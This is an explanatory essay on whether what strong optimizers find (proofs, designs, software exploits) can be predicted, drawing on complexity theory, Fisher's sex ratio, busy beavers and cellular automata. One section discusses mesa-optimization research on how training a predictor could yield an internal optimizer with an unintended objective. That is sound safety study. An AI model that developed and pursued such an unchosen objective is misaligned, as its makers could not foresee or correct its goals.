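# Predicting what a strong optimizer will find: proofs, designs and exploits that no equilibrium condition reveals

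## Optimizers, their records, and the predictor's problem

An optimizer is any process that looks through possibilities and keeps those that score well. Examples are an engineer comparing designs, natural selection, a chess program and an AI system. An optimizer's find is the object it ends up with, such as a proof, a machine part or a way of breaking into a computer. Outsiders can sometimes work out a find in advance from a condition it has to meet, as economists do with a market price, but often they cannot. Whether they can has become a practical question about AI, because language models learn largely by predicting text, and some of that text contains finds that somebody else made.

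For nearly eighty years, most mathematicians believed that no arrangement of points in a plane could have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a suitably scaled square grid with the same number of points. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements that do, and their lead over the grid grows as points are added. What could anyone have predicted about those arrangements the day before?

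Anyone in the field could have described what a better arrangement had to achieve decades before one was found. A row of n points gives n − 1 unit distances, and a plain square grid gives about 2n. Paul Erdős, the mathematician who posed the problem in 1946, rescaled the grid so that one distance recurs unusually often, and got n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. Because C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, the count rises only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could exceed this rate of growth. Refuting him required ever larger arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton has since shown that δ can be 0.014. This requirement describes the find correctly but gives no information about where to put the points.

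The experts' expectations about the arrangements themselves were mostly wrong. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shortened proof and their own recollections in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Timothy Gowers had given the problem a little thought, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April and did not expect an AI to settle one of them a month later. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample but made no progress.

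Sawin explains why the approach that worked had looked unpromising. The points of a square grid can represent the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural way to improve on the grid is to fix a richer number system and take more and more of its points. But every such system gives Erdős's growth rate again, so the calculation gives no reason to think the choice matters. The model's construction instead fixes the size of the region and moves through a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Tsimerman had thought of letting the systems grow this way and found the prospect "very scary".

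Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the mathematicians, believes that if somebody had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent on the model's solution. She may well be right, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble them, and the experts would still have had to search for the counterexample.

### What a record leaves out

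The paper that contains the proof is a record, meaning a text or data trace that contains a find, usually without the failed attempts that led to it. Some of those attempts survive in this case because OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works. Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who studied it, saw the model go quickly through a vast array of ideas from many parts of mathematics before it reached the crucial one and worked that out methodically, a search that is almost entirely absent from the finished proof.

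In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using a model made by their company, Anthropic, to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total, and one of them found a flaw that had been in the code for 27 years. That run cost less than $50, but the figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have picked out the successful run beforehand. The thousand runs were a search, which means generating candidates and testing or scoring them before settling on one, but a bug report can describe the flaw without mentioning the search.

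Now suppose another system, called a predictor, has to guess the contents of such a report or proof line by line, without having seen it. The predictor assigns probabilities to what comes next in a record, given what came before.

### Paying for a wrong guess

Language models start out as predictors of this kind. In the first stage of training, a network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then computes a penalty called the log loss, which is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in bits. A token given a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, because 8 is 2 to the third power. A probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and certainty adds none. Losses are summed along the text, so three tokens at 1/2 each also total 3 bits.

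*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, gives a medical example. A network is predicting the next word of a report on a patient with sudden confusion and tremors, and the report has reached the patient's blood ammonia level. The network gives 70 percent to "elevated" and 20 percent to "normal". The next word is "normal", so the loss is about 2.3 bits, compared with about half a bit if it had been "elevated". Training then adjusts every parameter in the network by a tiny amount to make "normal" more likely. The network had to predict the ammonia level from the symptoms, whereas the person who wrote the report only had to copy down a measurement.

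A find can be much harder to predict than one surprising word, and an idea from Gowers helps show how much harder. He and his group at Cambridge have been trying to say what makes a mathematical problem difficult. Roughly, their measure is the length in bits of the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct the proof. An expert who lacks a k-bit hint can try all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers suggests adding 2^k to the time the expert would need to finish the proof with the hint. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. In a book of stock hints, one bit is enough to specify whether to look for a counterexample or a proof. Gowers points out that the hint was worth more than one bit here, since hardly anyone expected the conjecture to fail. For an expert who had put the chance of failure at 1/8 (a number chosen only for illustration),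 the news would have carried 3 bits of information.

Sawin added the hint to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping a bound on the primes. Gowers guesses that the whole series of hints would be fairly short, and shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on the related problem of distinct distances, though he calls this wild speculation. If he is right, people who knew the field were only a few good hints away from the result, but they did not know which hints they needed. For a predictor reading the paper from the start, much of the difficulty would probably come where those ideas first appear, and the routine algebra after them would be easy to predict.

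### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, bases his short essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) on the gap between writing a text down and predicting it. He opposes the common argument that, because training teaches GPTs (OpenAI's family of language models) to imitate text that people wrote, nothing in the training can make a model smarter than those people.

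Yudkowsky replies that an imitator can write anything that would pass for human, while a predictor has to put probability on the one text that actually exists. That text may contain the result of a process that was much harder to carry out than to write down. His examples include lists that give the product of two primes before the primes themselves, results sections of scientific papers, which report what happened in an experiment, and news stories about events that perhaps no human was smart enough to foresee. People also spend hours or days polishing text that the model must predict in a fixed number of steps per token. A predictor even has to know a person well enough to foresee the mistakes that person makes without trying.

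Yudkowsky concludes that there is no law that a predictor need only be as intelligent as whoever produced the text. He also holds that a GPT's task is harder than being an actual human, so it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. He does not claim that the models of the day could do all of this, and he takes it as obvious that a GPT will not factor large numbers. How many bits a predictor would save on ordinary text by knowing such factors is a separate question. One commenter objected that the difficulty of a task does not show what a network will learn from it.

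Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, with the compact form of the idea, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance, and Sutskever disputed this. The New Atlantis, in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, quotes him from 2023 as saying that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality" behind it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the point with an example in which doctors can write up cases of a new disease without understanding it at all, but anyone who wants to predict what they write has to understand more than they do.

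### Two claims

Yudkowsky's essay concerns how much ability predicting a text can require, and it leaves open whether a network would do this by search or by some other means. Concluding from finds like the unit distance construction that the predictor itself runs a search requires two further claims.

The first claim is that an equilibrium condition does not reveal what an optimizer will find in an open-ended domain. An equilibrium condition is a statement that an optimal or stable outcome must satisfy, such as "no participant gains by changing course". In a simple market, such a condition can be enough to calculate the price. A domain is open-ended if nobody has listed its possible strategies or objects and people keep discovering better ones. Mathematics, engineering and computer security look like such domains. According to the claim, an equilibrium condition there lets an outsider recognise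 success but not work out beforehand what it will consist of. An outsider can even be sure that a strong optimizer will succeed and still have no idea how, which is called Vingean uncertainty.

The second claim is that predicting records of such finds therefore forces the predictor to search. If no condition yields the find, and the record omits the attempts, then a predictor that gives the find a high probability before reading it must have gone through candidates of its own. On this view a good predictor has no other way, which is a stronger claim than that searching would help or that some networks might do it.

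The forum post *Three questions about mesa optimizers* gives a plain version of the intuition. In its example, a network is trained to take in a function P and output the number between 0 and 1 at which P is largest, with a penalty for falling short of the true maximum. The network might learn to try many numbers and keep the best, or to take the derivative and close in on the answer with Newton's method, which repeatedly corrects a guess. The author cannot imagine the network doing well without some search or optimization, concludes that a successful network would necessarily contain an optimizer, and asks readers whether that seems right. The intuition does not carry over to a text predictor without further argument, because a predictor only has to assign a probability to an answer that someone else produced, whereas this network has to produce the best answer itself.

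The second claim matters for safety because, if true, it would affect the people who build predictors. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally among possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimizer, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the network it produces runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever happened to do well in training, not something the programmers wrote. An agent trained in mazes where every door is red may have learned to go to doors or to red things, and its makers may find out which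 only when it meets a blue door.

The builders of a text predictor specify only log loss. If predicting what optimizers find requires a network to search, then training on enough proofs, designs and exploits could produce an optimizer that nobody designed, with an objective that nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues list "unintended optimization" as one of their two main safety concerns. They worry most about searches whose objectives and methods carry over to the real world, so a network that searches internally through candidate proofs would be less worrying than one that searches through plans of action. In 2019 they wrote that the conditions under which training produces such networks were very poorly understood.

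There is some evidence that training a network to predict can produce procedures nobody built in. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict artificial sequences. They report that ordinary next-token training produced a subsidiary learning algorithm inside the network. Learning the pattern of an artificial sequence still falls short of searching for a proof. Good predictions also can't show by themselves that a network is an optimizer, since on Hubinger and colleagues' definition that depends on its internal structure and not on its outputs. A network might give the correct proof a high probability because it searched for it or because it had met the proof before, and the probability would look the same.

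## Conditions that give the answer and conditions that only test it

Equilibrium conditions sometimes reveal what an optimizer will find. A famous example from evolutionary biology is the sex ratio, where the optimizer is natural selection. In most species that reproduce sexually, about half of the young are male. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, explained in 1930 why selection favors this ratio.

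Charles Darwin had earlier put a similar argument into the first edition of *The Descent of Man*, but he took it out of the second. Hardly any later writer noticed the change, according to *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio*. In place of the argument, Darwin wrote that the problem was so intricate that it was safer to leave its solution "to the future", a remark that UBC's *Sex ratio theory* presents alongside Fisher's answer.

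### Fisher's sex ratio

The biologist W. D. Hamilton, in *Extraordinary sex ratios* (1967), condensed Fisher's reasoning into a few steps. If male births are rarer than female births, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female and can expect more offspring. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons therefore have more grandchildren than average, so the tendency spreads and male births become more common.

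Suppose a population of m males and f females has N offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average N/m offspring and females average N/f. With 20 males, 80 females and 400 offspring, a male averages 20 and a female 5. A mother of five who has one son and four daughters, matching the population's sex ratio, can expect 40 grandchildren. She can expect 100 if all five are sons and only 25 if all five are daughters. Offspring of the rarer sex therefore produce more grandchildren on average, and this advantage disappears only when N/m = N/f, which means m = f.

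At that point a son and a daughter are worth the same, but a mother who has only sons still does worse than the others, so the ratio does not drift. A model in Plus Magazine's *Mathematics sex evolution and parasitic wasps* helps to show why. Every mother has n children, and x is the proportion of them that are sons. One variant mother can have any x, while 2p other mothers always have equal numbers of sons and daughters. Together they have n(p + x) sons and n(p + 1 − x) daughters. The variant mother's sons therefore father a share x/(p + x) of the next generation, and her daughters bear a share (1 − x)/(p + 1 − x). For each of the other mothers the shares are ½/(p + x) and ½/(p + 1 − x). When each mother's two shares are added, the variant mother's total is lower than each of the others' by 2(x − ½)² divided by (p + x)(p + 1 − x). This difference is positive whenever x differs from ½, because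 her surplus of one sex makes that sex slightly too common.

Fisher stated the result in terms of the resources parents spend, so if raising a son took twice the resources of raising a daughter, parents would end up with half as many sons as daughters. Human parents have about 105 boys for every 100 girls. Fisher attributed this to more boys dying while still in their parents' care, which lowers the average amount parents spend on each boy.

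The derivation works because each of a mother's possible strategies can be described by a single number between 0 and 1, and biologists knew how to score each one by counting grandchildren. Setting the value of a son equal to the value of a daughter then gives an equation that can be solved in one line, without knowing which ratios arose earlier during selection.

Hamilton points out that Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio holds whatever mechanism determines sex. In mammals the mechanism is a pair of chromosomes, and in many turtles it is the temperature of the nest. Selection produced both the ratio and the mechanisms, but a biologist can derive only the ratio from Fisher's equation.

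### Candidates nobody has listed

The condition "no shorter valid proof of this theorem exists" is also an equilibrium condition, since it holds when no change would give a shorter valid proof. But a mathematician cannot solve it for the proof. The candidates are all the shorter texts, and no formula gives the validity of a text in the way that N/m gives the value of a son. In general, a mathematician has to check a text to learn whether it is a valid proof.

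"No exploit remains in this program" is harder still to use. An exploit is a way of making a program do something its owners want to prevent. The candidates include every input an attacker might send, in every order, and in combination with other software the developers may never have heard of. OpenBSD's developers wanted this condition to hold throughout the 27 years in which it did not, but they could not use it to work out where to look.

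Conditions like these are also only partly easy to test. A computer can check a fully written-out proof line by line, and running an exploit shows whether it works. But confirming that no shorter proof exists requires ruling out every shorter text, either one by one or with an argument that covers them all. People who call finds easy to check usually mean that it is easy to check whether a find works, not whether it is the best.

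### Too costly or too many

There are two separate reasons why nobody can read a find off its condition, and prime numbers show each of them on its own.

Suppose somebody multiplies two 1,000-bit primes (about 300 decimal digits each) and publishes the product. Only one pair of primes has that product, and anyone can test a proposed pair with a single multiplication. But no published method lets an ordinary computer find the pair in a reasonable time. The condition fully determines the answer, so the only difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find it. A predictor with unlimited computing time could work out the factors and predict them with zero log loss.

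Now suppose an optimizer picks any 1,000-bit prime. A computer can find one quickly by testing random numbers, because roughly one number in 700 of that size is prime. But there are about 2^990 such primes. A predictor who knows only that the number is a prime of this size has to spread its probability over all of them, for a log loss of about 990 bits, and unlimited computing time would not help. Information about how the optimizer chose the prime, such as which random numbers it drew, would help.

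Most finds in mathematics and engineering are probably difficult in both ways. Beating Erdős's grid took a new idea, and small changes to an arrangement that beats the grid give others that also beat it. The same is true of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which changes of coordinates turn into infinitely many more. A predictor that found its own disproof of either conjecture might still be badly wrong about the published one. If a program has fifty flaws, which one people report first depends a good deal on where they started looking.

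A convention can leave only one possible choice, as when the person picking primes always takes the smallest one with 1,000 bits. The same approach appears to work for proofs.

### When a short description is useless

"The first valid proof of T in dictionary order" describes exactly one text, provided that T has a proof and the ordering puts shorter texts before longer ones. This description is shorter than almost any proof. If any short description counted as giving the answer, every such proof would have had one before anybody found it, and it would be wrong to claim that the condition does not reveal the proof.

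The description is useless in practice because unpacking it takes far too long. A predictor needs a compact characterization, which is a short description from which that particular predictor can produce the find within the computing time it has. Computer scientists have several measures of how briefly one can describe an object, and they differ in how they treat time.

The oldest measure ignores running time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) defines the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x as the length of the shortest program that prints x when given no input. A string of a thousand repetitions of "01" has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Nearly all strings have no pattern, and the shortest program for such a string is essentially "print" followed by the string. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*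 (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) proves this by counting. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. The paper also shows that the choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

By this measure the first proof of T is very simple, however long it is. The program that finds it needs a proof checker, a copy of T, and a loop that generates texts in order and stops at the first one that passes. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) gives the general rule that the output of a deterministic computation is never more complex than its input and program together, apart from a constant. So a search can run for a billion years and produce almost nothing new by Kolmogorov's measure. The paper concludes that the classical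 theory is little use for studying search.

If the proof is 1,000 bits long (only about 125 characters), the loop goes through roughly 2^1000 shorter texts before reaching it. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this kind of hidden work, which he called logical depth. In the abstract of his original paper, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), he contrasts trivial sequences, such as a random one or one of all zeros, with the digits of π, which contain internal evidence of a "nontrivial causal history".

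*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) retraces how Bennett reached his definition. He started with the running time of the shortest program for the object. This measure is fragile because a program a few bits longer might be enormously faster, so he considered programs up to s bits longer than the shortest. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in less than d steps could itself be shortened by at least s bits. He regards those s bits as ad hoc assumptions that anyone who claims the object originated quickly has to make.

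A program that consists of "print" and the whole proof runs very fast, but it does not make the proof shallow, because it is far longer than the dictionary-order program, which prints the same text. The proof is deep if every fast program that prints it has to contain a large part of the answer. A particular proof may not meet this condition, since a clever idea might give a program that is both short and fast. Bennett concedes that the theory lacks tight lower bounds that would rule this out.

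### Putting a price on time

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, combines a program's length and running time. Kt(x) is the smallest total, over all programs that print x, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time adds one bit to a program's total. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) gives the practical motive for counting time, which is that a very short program is not much use if it takes a million years to answer. At a billion steps a second, a million years would add about 75 bits.

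The dictionary-order trick fails on this measure. If the first proof is L bits long, the loop has to try about 2^L shorter texts first. The logarithm of 2^L is L, so the total is at least L bits plus the length of the program, which is no better than writing the proof out.

Lu and Oliveira use Kt to study the problem of generating primes. A program can draw a random n-bit prime quickly, but without random numbers it must always produce the same one, and the fastest known method takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The program and the number n take few bits to write down, so the prime it prints has a Kt of about n/2. For a 1,000-bit prime that is about 500 bits, half the length of the number. Conversely, Levin showed that if some n-bit prime has a Kt of k, one can find a prime in roughly 2^k steps by running all short programs, giving each a suitable number of steps, until one of them prints a prime.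 Gowers uses similar reasoning when he counts 2^k for a missing k-bit hint.

A predictor, though, usually cannot get more running time by accepting a higher bit count. A language model gets a fixed number of steps per token, so it cannot use the extra time that 75 bits would represent. Time-bounded complexity, written K^t(x), is the better measure for this purpose. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x within a preset time limit t. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes it as the best compression achievable when the decompression has to finish in time. A conditional version, K^t(x | y), covers programs that start with some information y.

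Let y be everything the predictor knows, including the part of the record it has already read, and let t be the time it has. If K^t(x | y) is not much smaller than the length of x, the find has no compact characterization for that predictor.

Data compression programs give short codes to likely symbols, so anyone with a copy of a predictor can encode a text in about as many bits as the predictor's log loss on it, and decode it by running the predictor again. A predictor with a log loss of only 50 bits on a proof therefore provides a 50-bit description of the proof, which takes little more than the predictor's own computation to unpack. So if every description that can be unpacked in the available time is at least 1,000 bits long, no predictor with that time and knowledge can get its loss much below 1,000 bits.

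A predictor may not be able to reach the floor, because there may be a short, fast program for the find that nobody knows. The short series of hints that Gowers imagines for the unit distance problem would be an example.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether such a program exists. Lu and Oliveira report a 2020 theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that one-way functions exist if and only if estimating K^t for random strings is hard on average. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them, so cryptographers already assume that no efficient method can reliably detect short, fast descriptions. In practice, a statement that a find had no compact characterization nearly always means that nobody knew of one.

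Whether a description is compact also depends on what the predictor knows. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for any fixed result the fastest program just prints it. Once a proof has been in a predictor's training data, "the proof in that paper" may be enough to describe it, but the same words would have been useless before the paper was published. Bennett's slow-growth law offers a physical illustration. Fast processes can turn shallow objects into deep ones only with low probability, so a flask of sterile nutrient will not quickly become a bacterial culture unless a bacterium is added.

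### The busy beaver

The busy beaver problem has a one-line condition, but its answer took decades to establish. The problem is about Turing machines, simple model computers with a head that moves along an endless tape of cells. At each step, a table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which of the machine's n internal states comes next. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine with the symbols 0 and 1 takes before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. Machines that never halt are excluded.

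The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962 to give a simple example of something no program can compute. If a program could compute S(n) for every n, we could use it to decide whether any given machine ever halts, because a machine with n states that is still running after S(n) + 1 steps will never halt. Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no program can decide this for all machines. So the definition of S(n) is even less helpful than "the first valid proof in dictionary order", which a program could at least find eventually.

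For small n, people can still find the value by other means. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the first four values as 1, 6, 21 and 107, and proves that the fifth is 47,176,870. A two-day competition in Dortmund in 1983 produced a five-state machine that ran for 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that ran for 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can easily confirm by running it. It took until 2024 to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting.

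There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. The collaboration skipped redundant cases when generating them, which reduced the list to 181,385,789. Its members then ran the list through programs they wrote, called deciders, each of which can determine whether machines of a certain family halt. No decider worked on the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps of apparent chaos. Blanchard and colleagues compare such machines to deep-sea life, "only found by means of exploration". They checked the whole argument in Coq, a program that verifies proofs.

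Predicting the number was much easier than proving it. In 1983 the best guess anyone could have made was that the value was at least 134,467. After 1989 a good guess was available, and in 2020 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that the answer was 47,176,870 because no better machine had been found in 30 years. Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, wrote in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value to be 47,176,870. That number was correct, and it has since been proved. In 2020 a predictor could have correctly completed a sentence about S(5) without examining any Turing machines, because Marxen and Buntrock had already done the searching and published their champion.

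The six-state record holder runs too long to simulate directly. A contributor called mxdys found it in June 2025, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), nobody could physically write out the number of steps it takes to halt in standard notation. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the six-state value as unsolved. Whether one six-state machine, Antihydra, halts depends on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, an open question about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. Work on the remaining machines continues piecemeal. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that their number fell by 4.37 percent in March. In the same month, an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, helped prove a busy beaver value of 31,957,632 for Fractran, a programming language whose programs are lists of fractions.

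### Knowing that Deep Blue will win

An outsider who can't predict exactly what an optimizer will find can often still say something useful about it. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could be fairly confident that it would win games, even though they couldn't predict the moves it would use to win them.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, says that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict exactly what more intelligent ones will do. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well by making those moves. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who could not write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence.

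The result is Vingean uncertainty, in which an onlooker can predict the outcome of a game without being able to predict the moves. Suppose a position allows 20 legal moves and an onlooker, having no idea which one Deep Blue will play, gives each a 5 percent chance. Now replace Deep Blue with a player that picks a move at random using those same probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, and so is the log loss, about 4.3 bits a move. But the onlooker expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. A strange move is probably a blunder if the random player makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, that suggests the move is better than it looked.

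A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could run Deep Blue's program on paper and so predict every move. That is true, so the principle needs a time limit. The program is a complete and fairly short description of Deep Blue's play, but nobody could work out the moves from it by hand before the game ended, or in a lifetime. The principle also concerns exact prediction. A club player could foresee many of a grandmaster's moves, such as obvious recaptures, and still lose because of the few they missed.

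None of this applies to tic-tac-toe, where an adult can play perfectly and no computer can do better. Vinge's principle holds only in what Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a rich domain, where more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a program less capable than a person overall can also be unpredictable if it searches a part of the domain that people handle badly.

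The same entry describes solutions that an outsider could not recognise as solutions. People in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a plan to run river water over the walls. They could not have told from a sketch that an air conditioner would work, because they did not know the physics behind it, but they could have tested a working one by standing next to it. An easy test of a finished device may therefore not help a predictor, who works from descriptions.

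It is also not always safe to expect a strong optimizer to succeed. Arbital's counterexample to richness is a landscape with one inaccessible peak in the middle of a flat plain, where extra computing power brings no gradual improvement and a stronger optimizer may do no better than a weak one. Guessing the factors of a 2,000-bit number is much like that, since a wrong guess gives almost no clue to the right one. Searching for better factoring methods is different, because mathematicians have improved those step by step for decades. Whether to expect success therefore depends on whether the optimizer is searching through guesses or methods, which an outsider may not know.

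## Computational irreducibility and what it does and does not show

Nobody with pencil and paper could have worked out Deep Blue's moves in time, but a second copy of the machine could have. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a stronger kind of unpredictability computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method, even on a fast computer, computes its later states substantially faster than running it does. Irreducibility explains only part of why outsiders can't say beforehand what a search will find.

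### Rule 110, row by row

Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each one consists of an endless row of cells that hold 0 or 1 and a rule that determines each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Each rule is named by the number that its eight assignments form when read in binary.

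Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts Rule 110 into words. A 0 turns into a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 turns into a 0 if both of its neighbors are 1s. All other cells stay as they are. From a single 1, with endless 0s on either side, the first rows are these:

```
step 0           1
step 1          11
step 2         111
step 3        1101
step 4       11111
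step 5      110001
step 6     1110011
step 7    11010111
```

Between steps 2 and 3, for example, the middle 1 of 111 has a 1 on each side, so it becomes a 0, while the 0 just to the left of 111 becomes a 1. Later rows contain small structures that move across a regular background and collide. Nobody knows a formula for row n.

Some rules do have a shortcut. From a single 1 in row 0, Rule 158 gives 111, then 11101, then 1110011, then 111011101. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that every even-numbered row is 1110 repeated, with a 1 at the end. So we can write out row 1,000 directly in about 2,000 steps, one for each cell, while running the rule that far takes about a million cell updates.

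Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that most systems have no such shortcut. He developed the idea in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), where he wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He based this on a broader conjecture that any process that neither settles down nor repeats itself can carry out every possible computation. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects in *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022) that Wolfram neither defines "as many steps" precisely nor gives a formal proof.

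A complicated-looking pattern is weak evidence of irreducibility. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses Rule 90 to illustrate Wolfram's class of random-looking rules. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. By simple algebra, a cell is 1 after 1,024 steps if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start. We can therefore find its value from only two starting cells, without simulating the steps in between.

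### Skipping generations

Tabatabaei Ghomi's example of a reducible process is a population of bacteria that all divide in two every generation. One program counts them by adding new bacteria one at a time. By generation 64 it has made 2^64 − 1 additions, or about 18 billion billion. A second program doubles the total once per generation and needs 64 steps. A third uses the formula 2^n and gets 2^64 by starting with 2 and squaring six times (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), so it never computes the population of generation 63.

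The second program also saves an enormous amount of work, even though it goes through every generation. So a process can be reducible even if nobody has a formula that gives the final state directly.

### What mathematicians have proved

Zwirn and Delahaye set out to make Wolfram's idea precise. It would be too strict to call an automaton irreducible only if every program that computes row n has to compute all the earlier rows first, because a trivial change to a program would then disqualify Rule 110. Each of the Rule 110 rows above begins with a 1, so a program could leave that 1 off every row and put it back only at the end. This program would still be running the automaton, even though it never writes the earlier rows correctly.

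Under this definition, an automaton is irreducible if every program that computes row n for all n approximately follows the automaton's path. A program does so if it writes down some data for each step in turn, and a fixed second program can recover the true row from that data in much less time than an average step takes.

They prove from the definition that no program can beat the best row-by-row program by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes row n of an irreducible automaton must write data for every step, so we can insert the corrections as it runs and make it write every true row. All n corrections together add a negligible amount of time. The altered program works row by row, so it can't be faster than the best row-by-row program, and the original can't be faster than that by more than a constant factor.

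The allowance for approximate paths may still be too narrow to cover a program that runs the automaton with the 0s and 1s swapped in every row, because swapping a whole row back takes about as long as an average step. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn later modified the definitions to make them more robust.

Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether any particular process meets their definition. Their candidates include Rules 30 and 110, the nth prime, and 2^n written in decimal. The last two fail because they have known shortcuts, so even specialists can mistake a reducible process for an irreducible one. Writing out every power of 2 up to the nth takes on the order of n² operations on digits, whereas repeated squaring, with the fastest known ways of multiplying long numbers, takes only about n log n. For the nth prime, mathematicians have ways of counting primes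 without listing them all.

The time hierarchy theorem establishes, without unproven assumptions, that some computations resist shortcuts. It states that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. Zwirn and Delahaye use a version in which there are functions that a program can compute in about n² log² n steps but that no program can compute in about n². The usual proof defines a function that runs each program on the program's own text for a limited time and then gives the opposite answer, so no program that finishes within the limit can compute it.

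This theorem also limits how much anyone could speed up a universal machine, which can run any program. A good universal machine is slower than the programs it runs by only a logarithmic factor. If someone could speed it up by a factor of much more than log² n on everything, every function would become that much faster to compute, including those the theorem shows to be slow. When n is a million, log² n is about 400 (ignoring constant factors). So no general method for learning what programs will output can be vastly faster than running them.

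Rule 110 is universal as well. Cook showed that it can imitate any Turing machine if the starting row encodes the machine and its tape between two endlessly repeating patterns. At first this imitation seemed to take exponentially many steps because it relied on a slow method from the 1960s. Neary and Woods found an efficient version and used it to prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete (*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, 2006).

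P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 is in P if t counts toward the input's length, because running the rule from a short starting row takes on the order of t² updates. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with few computational resources.

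A parallel computer with one processor per cell takes a million rounds to run a million steps of Rule 110, because each round needs the results of the round before. A drastic shortcut would use a polynomial number of processors and predict t steps in a number of rounds that grows only as some power of log t, perhaps a few thousand in this case. If Rule 110 had such a shortcut, every problem in P would have one too. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems in P have no such shortcut, but nobody has proved it, according to Neary and Woods (2011) in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*.

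P-completeness still allows smaller savings, such as cutting a million rounds to a thousand. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore overstates the case when it says that computing a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence. For simplified models of a gas, *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* shows, under a second unproved assumption, that the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as the square root of t.

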